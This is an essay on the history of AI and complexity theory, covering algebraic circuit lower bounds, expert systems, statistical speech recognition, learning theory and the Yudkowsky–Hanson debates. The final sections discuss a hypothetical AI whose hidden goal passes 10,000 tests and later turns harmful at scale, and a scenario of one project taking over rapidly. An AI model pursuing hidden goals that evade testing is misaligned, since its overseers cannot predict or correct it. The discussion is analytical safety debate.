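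In 1979 Leslie Valiant defined VP and VNP, versions of P and NP for polynomials. An algebraic circuit starts with variables and constants, adds and multiplies them, and can reuse any intermediate result. VP contains the families of polynomials that circuits of polynomial size can compute, as long as the degree and the number of variables also grow polynomially. VNP contains sums of such polynomials over all 0-or-1 settings of some extra variables, and these sums can have exponentially many terms. The determinant is in VP. The permanent is as hard as any polynomial in VNP, except in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, because there plus and minus are the same and the permanent equals the determinant. Valiant conjectured that VP and VNP differ, which would mean that the permanent has no polynomial-size circuits outside those number systems.

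For decades nobody could prove that the permanent needs circuits larger than about n² log n, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs of Valiant's conjecture within about four hours of each other, both with computer-checked versions.

Anthropic's paper shows that, apart from a constant in the exponent, the circuits need at least 2 to the power of (log n)^(4/3) operations, which equals n to the power of (log n)^(1/3). With base-2 logarithms, the exponent (log n)^(1/3) is 2 when n is 256 and 3 when n is about 134 million. It grows very slowly but has no upper limit, so the bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. OpenAI's bound is slightly lower, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs end with a diagonalization,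 the method of Turing's proof and the Clock argument.

Neither proof settles P versus NP, because ordinary programs can do things that algebraic circuits can't, such as examining the individual digits of a number. Fortnow illustrates the difference in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Deciding whether a logical circuit ever outputs "true" is NP-complete even for very simple circuits, but whether an algebraic circuit in VP computes anything other than zero is easy to check with random inputs. This works because a polynomial that isn't always zero is rarely zero at a random point.

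### P versus NP in December 2026

The P versus NP question was still open in early December 2026. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but wrote on 3 December that he wouldn't see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every possible efficient algorithm fails, including every neural network of reasonable size, and he sees no good way to do that.

Theorems also show that some methods can't resolve the P versus NP question. Suppose every program could consult a box that instantly answers some fixed kind of question. P equals NP with some boxes but not with others. The Clock argument would still work with any box, because Clock could consult the same one. A proof made only of steps that work with any box therefore can't settle whether P equals NP. Gasarch (2026) uses this point in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* to illustrate what theorists call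 barriers.

Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, had moved the other way. The failure of the exponential time hypothesis had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent, and the proofs about the permanent brought it back to 96. A day later, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. OpenAI had just published a proof that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations and no fewer. Aaronson had never expected any lower limit above n² to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

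Fortnow's technical point still stands, since the new lower limits are for arithmetic and none applies to programs in general. His forecast is harder to defend. He admitted in November that he had given up predicting what AI would prove next, and the forecast covers his whole lifetime, while limits that had gone unproved for half a century were proved within a few weeks. But Aaronson's feeling doesn't show that the remaining gap is small.

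Even a proof settling whether P equals NP might not change much for people who build AI systems. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use. If P ≠ NP, satisfiability solvers and neural networks can still work well on the cases people care about, as they do now.

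## 1971 to 2009: From logic to statistical learning

The sixth item on Harris's list is the switch from logic to statistical learning. It has no single discoverer and no proof to check because it is a change in how researchers described their work. Researchers at first had good reasons to favor logic, and the case for it began as an argument against learning by trial and error.

### Knowledge as sentences

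At a conference in England in December 1958, McCarthy proposed a program called the advice taker. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1960) considered machines that improve by trying changes to their own programs, and saw two obstacles. Almost all the changes would do nothing interesting, and an improvement that a person could describe in one sentence might require alterations throughout the program. Samuel's checkers program could adjust its weights, but no existing scheme could discover an abstract principle of play. McCarthy concluded that a program can learn something only if people could also tell it directly.

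In his example, a man at his desk wants to get to the airport. The program has about sixteen premises in logic. They include the facts that the desk and the car are at home and that home and the airport are in the same county. They also include the rules that one can walk around the home and drive around the county, and that if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z. The program should deduce from these premises that the man must walk to his car. Anyone could improve the program by adding a sentence, without knowing how it worked inside, and the same sentence could serve many purposes.

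In the discussion afterwards, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said the paper belonged in a journal of half-baked ideas. He pointed out that "at" has to apply to a man sitting near a desk. But if being near something counts as being at it, a chain of nearby objects would put everything at everything else. More careful premises can fix this, but most everyday words need the same treatment.

### The frame problem

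The best-known difficulty was specifying what an action doesn't change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of an object that someone paints blue and then moves to the garden. One rule gives an object's colour after painting, and another gives its position after moving. These rules don't imply that the object in the garden is blue, because neither excludes a change of colour during the move. The obvious remedy is to add a rule for each property an action doesn't affect, but 100 actions and 500 properties would then require almost 50,000 rules.

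Shakey's planner had avoided this with the convention that facts stay the same unless an action's description lists them as changing. That convention was harder to express in logic. In ordinary logic, adding a premise never invalidates an earlier conclusion, but the rule that things stay as they are has exceptions that nobody can list in advance. Researchers therefore invented logics that draw conclusions from the interpretations with the fewest exceptions.

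In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published an example that exposed a problem with these logics. Someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots at Fred. We expect Fred to die, which is an exception to the rule that living people stay alive. But if the gun somehow became unloaded during the wait, Fred lives, and the exception is to the rule that loaded guns stay loaded. Each outcome requires one exception, so the logic doesn't rule out either one.

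Researchers found ways around this too, and the Encyclopedia considers the technical problem more or less solved. So the frame problem didn't prove that logic was hopeless, but researchers took almost thirty years to formalise what every child assumes about a painted chair.

### Expert systems and evidence counted twice

A more modest plan was to write down what specialists know about one narrow subject. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan developed at Stanford in the 1970s, diagnosed blood infections and meningitis with several hundred rules. A rule might be that a gram-positive organism that grows in clumps is probably *Staphylococcus*. In 1979, outside specialists judged 65 percent of its recommended treatments acceptable, slightly better than the highest score among five members of Stanford's medical faculty.

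Such rules have exceptions, so Shortliffe and Buchanan gave each one a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 showing how much the evidence should change one's belief. Two positive factors a and b combine to a + b − ab, so 0.5 and 0.9 make 0.95. Shortliffe and Buchanan wanted to avoid probability theory because it seemed to need either far more data than doctors had or unrealistic assumptions of independence.

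The formula for combining certainty factors reintroduced the assumption that pieces of evidence are independent. Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, uses the example of radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands of people had died at Chernobyl. If each report has a certainty factor of 0.6, two of them combine to 0.84 and all three to about 0.94. If the three reporters had relied on the same telephone interview, the combined factor should be close to 0.6, but the formula still gives 0.94.

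Certainty factors could also put diagnoses in the wrong order. Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, imagined evidence that raises the probability of one disease from 80 to 90 percent and of another from 20 to 80 percent. The first increase covers half the remaining distance to certainty and the second covers three quarters, so the factors are 0.5 and 0.75. A program that ranks diseases by certainty factor would rank the second disease higher, even though its probability is 80 percent and the first's is 90.

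Heckerman showed in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (2013, originally from 1986) that even the definition of certainty factors was inconsistent. If a disease has a 40 percent chance and two pieces of evidence have factors of 0.7 and −0.5, applying the favourable evidence first raises the chance to 82 percent, and the unfavourable evidence then halves it to 41. In the opposite order, the chance falls to 20 percent and then rises to 76. MYCIN's formulas gave the same answer in either order, so they can't have been calculating what its designers had defined.

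Adams thought MYCIN did well anyway because its chains of reasoning were short. Heckerman traced the errors to the habit of treating uncertain rules like logical ones. If two lines are parallel, they never meet, no matter how one learned that they are parallel or what else one knows. An alarm suggests a burglary, but less strongly after news of an earthquake. *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (2013), another reissued paper from the 1980s, reports that MYCIN's designers had themselves written that many of their rules didn't stand on their own as logical rules do.

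### The Fifth Generation

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry made the largest investment in logic, the Fifth Generation Computer Project. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives its cost from 1982 to 1992 as 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, and its staff as around 100 young engineers. They adopted logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules, and the computer runs it by searching for a proof. Given that Ann is Bob's parent, that Bob is Carol's parent, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can work out that Ann is Carol's grandparent. Many steps of such a proof can run at the same time, and Kowalski (2009), in *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation*, expected this to suit computers with many processors. *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency* (Ueda, 2018) describes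 parallel inference as the project's technical goal.

The engineers built the machines and the software to run them. *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project* concluded that people could build a whole useful computing system on logic programming. But ordinary workstations had meanwhile become cheaper and faster. To make the parallel language practical, its designers had also dropped the automatic backtracking that let earlier logic languages try another rule when one failed, so programmers had to write more of the search themselves.

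The project's announcement set off an international race that lasted more than a decade, according to *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race* (Garvey, 2020). As a test of the logical programme, though, the project mostly showed that even with good machinery for using facts, people still had to write the facts down.

### McDermott changes his mind

After years of work on extending logic, McDermott gave up on the idea in "A Critique of Pure Reason", also published in 1987. Logicists, as he called them, thought that researchers could write down what people know without first deciding how a program would use it. McDermott argued that this works only if the program reasons by deduction, which has fixed rules, and that very few interesting inferences are deductions. Someone who sees an empty soda cup and infers what happened to the soda is looking for a plausible explanation, and the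 extended logics hadn't captured this kind of inference well. He concluded that researchers had to write programs and treat the stored knowledge as something for those programs to manipulate, but he didn't propose statistics as the alternative to logic.

McCarthy had read McDermott's argument before it was published. In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), he conceded that nobody had managed to write down what people know, and that even toy worlds presented serious problems. *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), a draft reply found with the notes in his computer files, argues that the real question is which inferences deduction can usefully carry out. It points out that people could see that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles long before anyone had axioms for geometry. Turning such knowledge into deductive mathematics had always taken many years, so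 the draft concludes that slow progress was no reason to stop.

This is a fair defence, but it is hard to tell from outside whether a programme is slow or stuck. In his notes, McCarthy also called logic "the only game in town" and wrote that the way to beat it was to find something a lot better that wasn't "just logic in disguise". A group at IBM had been working on a possible alternative for fourteen years.

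### Speech recognition before IBM's success

In 1971 the US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, began a five-year project on understanding speech. It wanted systems that could understand connected sentences drawn from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, misinterpreting fewer than 10 percent of the sentences. Most groups wrote rules about sounds, grammar and subject matter by hand, and some put each kind of knowledge in a separate module and passed tentative interpretations between the modules.

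Harpy, which Bruce Lowerre wrote at Carnegie Mellon University, met the target in 1976 by understanding 95 percent of the test sentences. Lowerre combined the grammar, the pronunciations and the way words run together into one network of about 15,000 states. Every path through the network was a sentence Harpy could recognise, and it searched for the path that best matched the sound. It saved time by continuing only the paths whose scores were close to the best so far.

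Harpy's network came from an earlier Carnegie Mellon system, James Baker's Dragon, which used hidden Markov models. Such a model moves through a series of states that the listener can't observe. Each state has a probability of leading to each other state and of producing each sound, so a program can calculate which series of states most probably produced the sounds. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, calls Dragon clearly the best system in the project, although Harpy was faster and got the credit for meeting the goals. Frederick Jelinek was himself an insider who ran IBM's rival group, and Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, warns that insiders have written most histories of AI. But Harpy and Dragon shared the most important design decision, which was to put all the knowledge in a single network and search it once.

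The systems were hard to compare because they used different grammars. Two of Harpy's rivals understood only 44 and 24 percent of their sentences, but their grammars allowed between three and six times as many words at each point. The project measured difficulty by the average number of words that could come next. Jelinek considered this a false measure and replaced it with perplexity, which is 2 raised to the entropy per word. If a grammar allows only one word at nine points out of ten and 91 equally likely words at the tenth, the average is 10 words, but the total entropy over the ten words is only 6.5 bits and the perplexity is about 1.6. Jelinek put the perplexity of ARPA's task at 2 and that of IBM's first artificial grammar at 7.

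### The noisy-channel rule

IBM's interest in speech recognition was partly commercial. Jelinek recalls that the company worried that computers would become so powerful that customers would stop needing better ones, and speech recognition was likely to need a lot of computing power. IBM started its speech recognition group in 1972, and Jelinek, who came for a summer job, was soon leading it.

He and his colleague Lalit Bahl had both written doctoral theses on information theory, and they treated speech as a message sent through Shannon's noisy channel. The speaker has a string of words W in mind, the channel turns it into a sound A, and the recogniser has to recover W. It should choose the words with the highest probability given the sound, which Bayes's rule expresses as

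P(W | A) = P(W) × P(A | W) / P(A)

The probability of the sound, P(A), is the same for every candidate, so the recogniser can ignore it and choose the W that maximises P(W) × P(A | W). The group called P(W) the language model and P(A | W) the acoustic model. In the following example, with invented figures, the sound fits "the stuffy nose" slightly better.

| Candidate | P(W) | P(A given W) | Product |
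|---|---|---|---|
| the stuffy nose | 1 in 50 million | 3 in 1,000 | 6 in 100 billion |
| the stuff he knows | 1 in 10 million | 2 in 1,000 | 20 in 100 billion |

The recogniser chooses "the stuff he knows". If these are the only candidates, it is about 77 percent likely to be right. In a doctor's letters, where stuffy noses are more common, the answer might be different. The rule also lets engineers train the two models separately, so they can improve the language model with ordinary text that nobody has read aloud.

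Around 1978 the group switched from artificial grammars to IBM's office correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, and now had to estimate P(W) for real English. The linguist Stan Petrick had said he would "just make a little grammar", but he never did. The group settled for trigrams, which predict each word from the two before it by counting how often the three occur together.

A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion trigrams, and most never occur in any collection of text. If the program gave those a probability of zero, it would get any sentence containing one wrong. The group therefore mixed in the counts for pairs and single words. Suppose a trigram has never occurred, but its last word follows the previous one 0.2 percent of the time and makes up 0.01 percent of all words. With weights of 0.6 for trigrams, 0.3 for pairs and 0.1 for single words, the estimate is 0.6 × 0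 + 0.3 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.0001, or about 0.0006.

By 1984 the resulting system, Tangora, could transcribe sentences in roughly real time if the speaker paused between words and had trained it on their own voice. Its builders still felt "sure" that grammar would improve on trigrams. They tried adding parts of speech, which didn't help. Methods based on decision trees helped a little, but not enough to justify the extra complexity. They also paid for a large collection of sentences with grammatical diagrams, drawn by native speakers rather than linguists because they cared more about quantity than accuracy.

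The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science describes a project on how IBM separated speech recognition from the imitation of human reasoning and made it purely a matter of processing data. The historian Xiaochang Li took the title of her article on the subject from the group's slogan, "There's no data like more data". Moore, in *There's No Data Like More Data*, reports that systems trained on large collections of speech readily beat those that rely more on phonetics and linguistics. (Richard Sutton later cited the same history as evidence for the importance of computing power.)

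### Translation as the same problem

In 1987 the IBM group applied its formula to translation. It pretended that a French speaker had thought of an English sentence E, which the channel had turned into the French sentence F, and looked for the E that made P(E) × P(F | E) largest. Its data were the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which were published in both languages.

The program had no dictionary, so it had to infer which words correspond. Suppose it has only two pairs of sentences, "la maison" with "the house" and "la fleur" with "the flower". At first it divides the credit for each French word equally between the two English words in the paired sentence. In total, "the" receives twice as much credit for "la" as for "maison" or "fleur", because "la" appears in both pairs. The program therefore estimates that "the" produces "la" half the time and "maison" a quarter of the time,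 while "house" produces "maison" half the time. When it divides the credit again using these estimates, "house" gets two thirds of the credit for "maison". With more rounds, "house" gets nearly all of it.

A conference rejected the group's first results in 1988. One reviewer wrote that the field had recognised statistical translation as a mistake by 1950, and that "the crude force of computers is not science". By 2012, as American Scientist noted, Google and Microsoft used the method for their translation services. It translated the French proverb about a scalded cat that fears cold water into good English, though a human translator might have preferred the English proverb "once burned, twice shy".

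### Bayesian networks

While the speech engineers were avoiding rules, Judea Pearl and others were working out how to combine uncertain rules correctly. They used Bayesian networks, which are drawn with arrows from each cause to its direct effects. In Heckerman's example, either a burglary or an earthquake can set off a burglar alarm.

- The chance of a burglary is 0.0001, and the chance of an earthquake is 0.0003.
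- The alarm sounds with probability 0.95 after a burglary alone, 0.2 after an earthquake alone, 0.96 after both and 0.01 after neither.

To find the probability of a burglary when the alarm sounds, the program adds up the cases. A burglary and an alarm occur together with probability about 0.000095, and an alarm occurs for any reason with probability about 0.01015. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.94 percent, nearly a hundred times the original 0.01 percent. If the radio then reports an earthquake, the probability falls to 0.05 percent, which is 0.0001 × 0.96 divided by (0.0001 × 0.96 + 0.9999 × 0.2). But if nobody knows whether the alarm has sounded, news of the earthquake leaves the probability of a burglary at exactly 0.01 percent.

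Certainty factors can't reproduce this without a separate rule for every combination of observations. The network needs only six numbers, because variables with no arrow between them affect each other only indirectly. The savings grow quickly with the number of variables. A complete table for 30 yes-or-no variables has about a billion entries, while a network in which no variable has more than three direct causes needs at most 240.

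In the 1980s Pearl, a computer scientist trained in electrical engineering, worked out how to tell from the diagram which facts are relevant to which others, and how to update the probabilities by passing messages along the arrows. Shortliffe himself came to accept the networks, writing with Heckerman in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* that they overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors. This seems to fit only partly with Harris's account, in which a flawed system shows people what the theory has to explain. The diagrams themselves didn't depend on any expert system, since Heckerman names several earlier inventors of such networks, starting with the geneticist Sewall Wright in 1921. MYCIN's flaws probably helped mainly by showing AI researchers why they needed the networks.

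### What it means to learn from examples

Trigrams and Bayesian networks left open why a rule that fits old examples should work on new ones. In 1984 Leslie Valiant made this question precise by defining what it means to learn. The learner receives examples drawn at random from an unknown source and labeled by an unknown rule from a known class. The class is learnable if an algorithm can, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new examples from the same source. The time and number of examples the algorithm needs may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the complexity of the examples. Researchers later named this "probably approximately correct" learning.

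For a class of N rules, a short calculation gives a sufficient number of examples.

1. Take a bad rule, one that is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time. It agrees with one random example with probability less than 1 − ε.
2. It agrees with all of m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. There are at most N bad rules, so the probability that any of them agrees with all the examples is less than N × e^(−εm).
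4. This is no more than δ if m is at least (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Suppose each example has 20 yes-or-no features, and a rule requires some to be "yes", requires others to be "no", and ignores the rest. There are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, such rules. To be 99 percent sure of a rule that is at least 95 percent accurate, 532 examples are enough. Doubling the number of features to 40 squares the number of rules, but 971 examples are enough. The calculation also gives a reason to prefer simple theories, because at most 2ᵇ rules fit in b bits, and choosing from fewer rules takes fewer examples.

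The bound is useless when there are infinitely many rules, as when the parameters can be any numbers. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, working in Moscow, had dealt with that case in a 1971 paper. They counted the ways a class of rules can divide the examples, treating two rules as the same if they give the same answers on all of them. There are infinitely many straight lines, but they can separate 100 points on a page into two labelled groups in at most 9,902 ways, out of about 10³⁰ possible labellings. A line that separates the examples correctly is therefore unlikely to do so by luck.

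The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. It is three for straight lines on a page, because no line can separate opposite corners of a square from the other two. Enough examples will guarantee that performance on old data is a reliable guide to performance on new data, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the dimension is finite.

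### Whether theory led the switch

The theory of learnability came too late to have caused the switch in speech recognition. IBM's group started twelve years before Valiant's paper, and Tangora reached its target the year the paper appeared. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had developed their theory earlier, but few AI researchers in the West paid attention to it until the late 1980s. Vapnik and Chervonenkis could also draw on earlier practical work. People had been experimenting with the perceptron, a simple learning machine, since the 1950s, and Vapnik had helped develop a pattern-recognition method in 1963.

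Theory did lead practice later on. In 1992 Vapnik and his Bell Labs colleagues Bernhard Boser and Isabelle Guyon introduced a form of the support vector machine, which separates two groups of examples with the widest possible gap. The method drew on Vapnik's earlier work and became one of the standard methods of the following decade.

IBM's engineers relied on older theory, including the work of Bayes and Shannon and an algorithm that Andrew Viterbi had published in 1967 for decoding messages. Jelinek says they thought of the noisy channel immediately because of their doctoral work, so the idea came from their training rather than from watching handwritten rules fail, although information theory had itself grown out of engineering. Engineering experience then convinced them, and later everyone else, of how much the idea could achieve. They had expected to need grammar, but their experiments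 kept showing that they could do without it.

Peter Norvig describes making this switch himself in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He had spent about 14 years trying to make language programs work with logical rules before he took up probability, and he saw everyone around him making the same change and nobody going the other way. So Harris was largely right about why the field switched, but most of the tools it needed already existed.

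### Prediction and understanding

In 2009 Norvig and two colleagues at Google, Alon Halevy and Fernando Pereira, argued in "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" that simple models with a great deal of data usually beat elaborate models with less. They thought speech recognition and translation had advanced first because people produce transcripts and translations, but not grammatical diagrams, in their ordinary work. An earlier experiment by Michele Banko and Eric Brill supported their argument. It tested several methods for choosing between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than", on up to a billion words of text. All the methods were still improving at that size, and adding data mattered more than the choice of method.

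The lesson counts as an insight under Harris's view because it is a general regularity that people noticed in many working systems and that changed what they built. It applies only to problems with plenty of data, which Google was unusually well placed to find.

Noam Chomsky, whose theory of grammar had dominated linguistics, objected to this idea of success. At a symposium at MIT in 2011, he said that researchers considered it a success to approximate "unanalyzed data", which he thought was new in the history of science. In an interview the next year, he imagined replacing a physics department with a computer that analyses endless video of what happens outside the window. The computer might predict the next scene better than any physicist, but it wouldn't explain anything.

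Norvig replied that science has always involved both collecting facts and explaining them, and that understanding speech is a matter of probability because listeners must work out what a speaker most likely meant. He also answered older objections. In 1969 Chomsky had called the probability of a sentence an "entirely useless" notion, mainly because any new sentence would have a probability of zero. Smoothing of the kind IBM used removes that problem. In Chomsky's most famous example, "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse order are not, though neither had occurred before. Pereira found in 2001 that a simple statistical model trained on newspapers made the grammatical version 200,000 times more probable.

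Norvig accepted Chomsky's proof that chains of word probabilities can't capture all of English. In "she never, ever, ever fiddles", the verb must agree with "she" however many times the speaker says "ever", so a model that uses only a fixed number of preceding words will miss the agreement if "ever" is repeated enough times. But the proof applies to only one kind of statistical model, and others can keep track of such connections. Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science* sides with Norvig on the whole.

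Chomsky's complaint about explanation is harder to answer with better predictions. An example from Norvig's essay helps show why. If every justice of the US Supreme Court shakes hands with every other, n justices make n(n − 1)/2 handshakes. A table for zero to nine justices makes the same predictions for the present court, but only the formula still works if Congress adds a tenth. Norvig thinks people can gain this kind of understanding of a statistical model by studying where it succeeds and fails, though IBM's engineers had built a working model without it.

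## 2008 to 2017: The debate over whether AI still lacked a basic insight

IBM's engineers had shown that people could build useful language systems without being able to explain language. In December 2008 Yudkowsky argued that building a general AI in the same way would be a mistake. Hanson doubted that a few insights could matter as much as Yudkowsky thought. Harris expected people to find the insights they needed by building systems.

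### Yudkowsky's case for understanding first

In a post called "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", Yudkowsky listed five plans he had heard for building AI. One was to buy a supercomputer as fast as the brain and run the best available neural networks on it. The others were to wait for the internet to become complex enough to think, to type in a huge number of common-sense facts, to copy a brain from detailed scans, and to evolve an AI on an enormous computer. He thought people liked these plans because none required anyone to understand how intelligence works.

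He didn't claim that they must all fail. Copying a brain or rerunning evolution would eventually work, he wrote, though evolution might take a computer the size of the Moon. His argument, including what he wrote in the comments, was roughly this:

1. Natural selection produced human minds without understanding anything, so people could produce an AI without understanding it.
2. Someone who doesn't know why a system works can't predict what it will do, and so can't know that it is safe.
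3. Stars, chemistry and life all seemed mysterious once, and became much easier to deal with when scientists understood them. Intelligence need not be different.
4. People should therefore understand intelligence before they build it, because only then could they know that the result was safe.

The conclusion would still hold if engineers reached human-level AI without any new insight, since the first premise allows for that. The argument depends mostly on the second premise. The third premise is an analogy, which shows that an insight can transform a field but not that one is attainable in AI.

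Yudkowsky's example of flight supports him less than he suggested. He wrote that it's hard to build a flying machine if all you know is that birds somehow fly, and that you need a concept of lift. George Cayley had that concept around 1800, and people then knew what to aim for. But a century later the Wright brothers found that their gliders produced much less lift than they had calculated from published figures, so they built a wind tunnel and measured about 200 wing shapes. They flew in 1903, 15 years before Ludwig Prandtl published a good mathematical theory of lift on real wings.

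Yudkowsky also believed that a few insights could take AI from below human ability to far above it. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later LessWrong review of the debate's predictions, he expected it to take about ten insights, with perhaps only one or two important ones. His main evidence was the human brain. A chimpanzee's brain has a quarter the volume of ours, but four chimpanzees can't do the work of one person, so he inferred that modest changes in design can have enormous effects. A small team with the right design might then pull ahead of the rest of the world within weeks, an event the two men called "foom".

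### Hanson's case for accumulated content

Hanson divided a mind into architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, and content, meaning its many small, modular ones. By content he meant more than facts such as the capital of France. Anything that helps a mind pay attention to the right things counts, including the expectations about the world that a baby is born with. His argument went as follows:

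1. A capable mind needs an enormous amount of content, as a cell or a developed economy does.
2. People gain content piece by piece. As a technology matures, they settle on common designs, which makes it easier to share the pieces.
3. Powerful new architectures are rare.
4. AI as a whole might therefore improve very quickly, but no single project is likely to get far ahead of the others.

In a post called "Wrapping Up", Hanson imagined a project that finds twenty deep insights, each of which doubles its system's effectiveness and so provides just enough help to find the next. The total gain would be 2²⁰, or about a million, which he thought was nowhere near enough for one project to take over the world. With only ten insights, each would have to quadruple the system's effectiveness to reach even that figure. Hanson had seen nothing like this in AI research, where people mostly rearranged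 a few old architectural ideas in systems "starved for content".

Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby wasn't an example of raw data going into the right architecture. Hanson replied that babies inherit a lot of information about which patterns to expect, and that parents then direct their attention and tell them things. Yudkowsky said he imagined an AI in much the same way, but with far less built in. Both thought a mind needs architecture and content, but they disagreed about how much content a good architecture could acquire by itself.

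This disagreement shaped their views of Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to enter common-sense knowledge by hand as statements in logic. Hanson admired the project, whose founder, Douglas Lenat, had concluded from an earlier program that AI systems learned slowly because they knew too little. Yudkowsky thought Cyc understood almost nothing. He proposed replacing all its English names with random strings and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play just as well after this change, but he expected that Cyc could do little more than some simple mathematics.

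### Harris's two projects

Harris thought that engineering projects already under way, such as Thrun's cars and Ng's helicopters, could build on one another and, over decades, add up to AI equivalent to a human. He noted that the same kind of exploratory development had kept computer hardware improving exponentially for forty years.

Thrun's group at Stanford won a 132-mile desert race for driverless cars in 2005. A year earlier, no car had managed more than about seven miles. The car, Stanley, measured the ground ahead with lasers, but small errors in its estimate of its own tilt made flat ground look like an obstacle. The group's software allowed for larger errors when more time had passed between two measurements. The group set the thresholds for detecting obstacles by having a person drive the car while the program treated the ground under its wheels as safe. The lasers worked well only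 at short range, so the program also learned what the safe ground nearby looked like on camera and searched for similar ground farther away, which let Stanley drive faster.

Ng's group recorded an expert pilot flying the same helicopter stunts several times. The pilot made mistakes on each flight, but usually different ones. The program treated every flight as a distorted copy of the path the pilot intended, and stretched or compressed the recordings in time until they lined up. Speech engineers had developed this kind of alignment to match words spoken at different speeds. The program then estimated the intended path, and the helicopter often flew it better than the pilot had.

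Both projects are good examples of accumulated engineering, because the groups solved particular difficulties one by one and borrowed methods from elsewhere. But the projects also had a clear measure of success and a person who could demonstrate the task. Harris was extrapolating from such projects to human-level AI. He seems to have realised this, since he invited people to argue that it couldn't happen.

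In another comment a day or so later, Harris wrote that insights help researchers communicate, avoid useless experiments and design more informative ones, but rarely make any one system radically better. If he was right, insights could be indispensable without giving their discoverers a decisive lead, because everyone who reads about them benefits.

### Objections at the time

Hanson replied to Yudkowsky's post that some systems can be just "a mass of details", and that people have to master the details to master the system. Any forecast that relies on future insights also depends on how often they occur and how many AI still needs. Harris's list has seven insights from about seven decades, so ten more at the same rate would take about a century. The list was only a quick sample, and insights needn't arrive at a steady rate, but such a slow rate is a serious problem for anyone expecting a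 few people to find all the remaining insights soon.

Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist and whether people can find them in a reasonable time are separate questions. They are, but his forecast of a small team pulling ahead requires both that such insights exist and that people can find them in time. The next day he described tiring himself out on a walk while trying to work out why he believed that so much of the AI problem would reduce to large insights. He didn't report finding a convincing reason, and instead returned to the differences between human and chimpanzee brains. Hanson thought those differences might reflect a single gain, the ability to accumulate knowledge through culture.

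Some readers cited evolution to object to the argument about safety. One commenter wrote that blind evolution is the only process known to have produced human minds, and that people are still generally friendly to one another. This objection is weaker than it looks, because humans evolved in groups where cooperation was often an advantage, and an AI's builders might not reproduce those conditions. People also tend to treat other species much less well than they treat one another.

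Harris objected that Yudkowsky was attacking ideas that serious researchers had already given up. Yudkowsky largely agreed. He praised statistical learning because its users could often say what kind of regularity an algorithm relied on, and said his complaint was mainly about startups and projects aiming at "true AI". The comparison with alchemy therefore applies to much less of the field.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street. The question was whether the first projects to achieve an intelligence explosion would quickly control an unusually large share of the new world. Hanson (2011), in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, reports that before the debate the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40, and afterwards it favoured Hanson by 33 to 32. Both had lost votes, and Hanson thought one could probably infer little about him from the result.

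### A conversation in October 2013

On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky discussed strategy with four people who had thought about the same problems. Luke Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked. Holden Karnofsky was co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Jacob Steinhardt was a computer science graduate student at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was a biophysicist there. MIRI (2014) published an edited transcript.

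Muehlhauser said that the easiest and fastest route to general AI was probably a massive "kluge" of machine learning and narrow algorithms. MIRI wanted a basic insight for safety, because it expected such a system to be hard to control, not because it assumed the field would get stuck without one.

Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that can make people happy only by making them smile, and whose behaviour has looked good 10,000 times. If it later becomes powerful enough to fill the world with artificial smiling faces, it may do that instead. The programmers could not have predicted this from the earlier tests, because they had never known what its goal was. Yudkowsky trusted statistical guarantees within their limits, but like Valiant's theory of learning, they apply only to new cases from the same source as the old ones, and a much more powerful AI would face different cases. Steinhardt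 and Amodei found this kind of failure implausible, because they thought a system with such a crude grasp of happiness would have failed long before it became powerful.

In the same conversation, Yudkowsky and Steinhardt disagreed about how AI research proceeds. Yudkowsky said that people first look for effective algorithms, try to interpret them only secondarily, and use them even if their insides prove hard to understand. Steinhardt said that in his experience researchers usually have some theoretical reason for trying a method and find more justification later if it works, so finding methods and justifying them are "interleaved".

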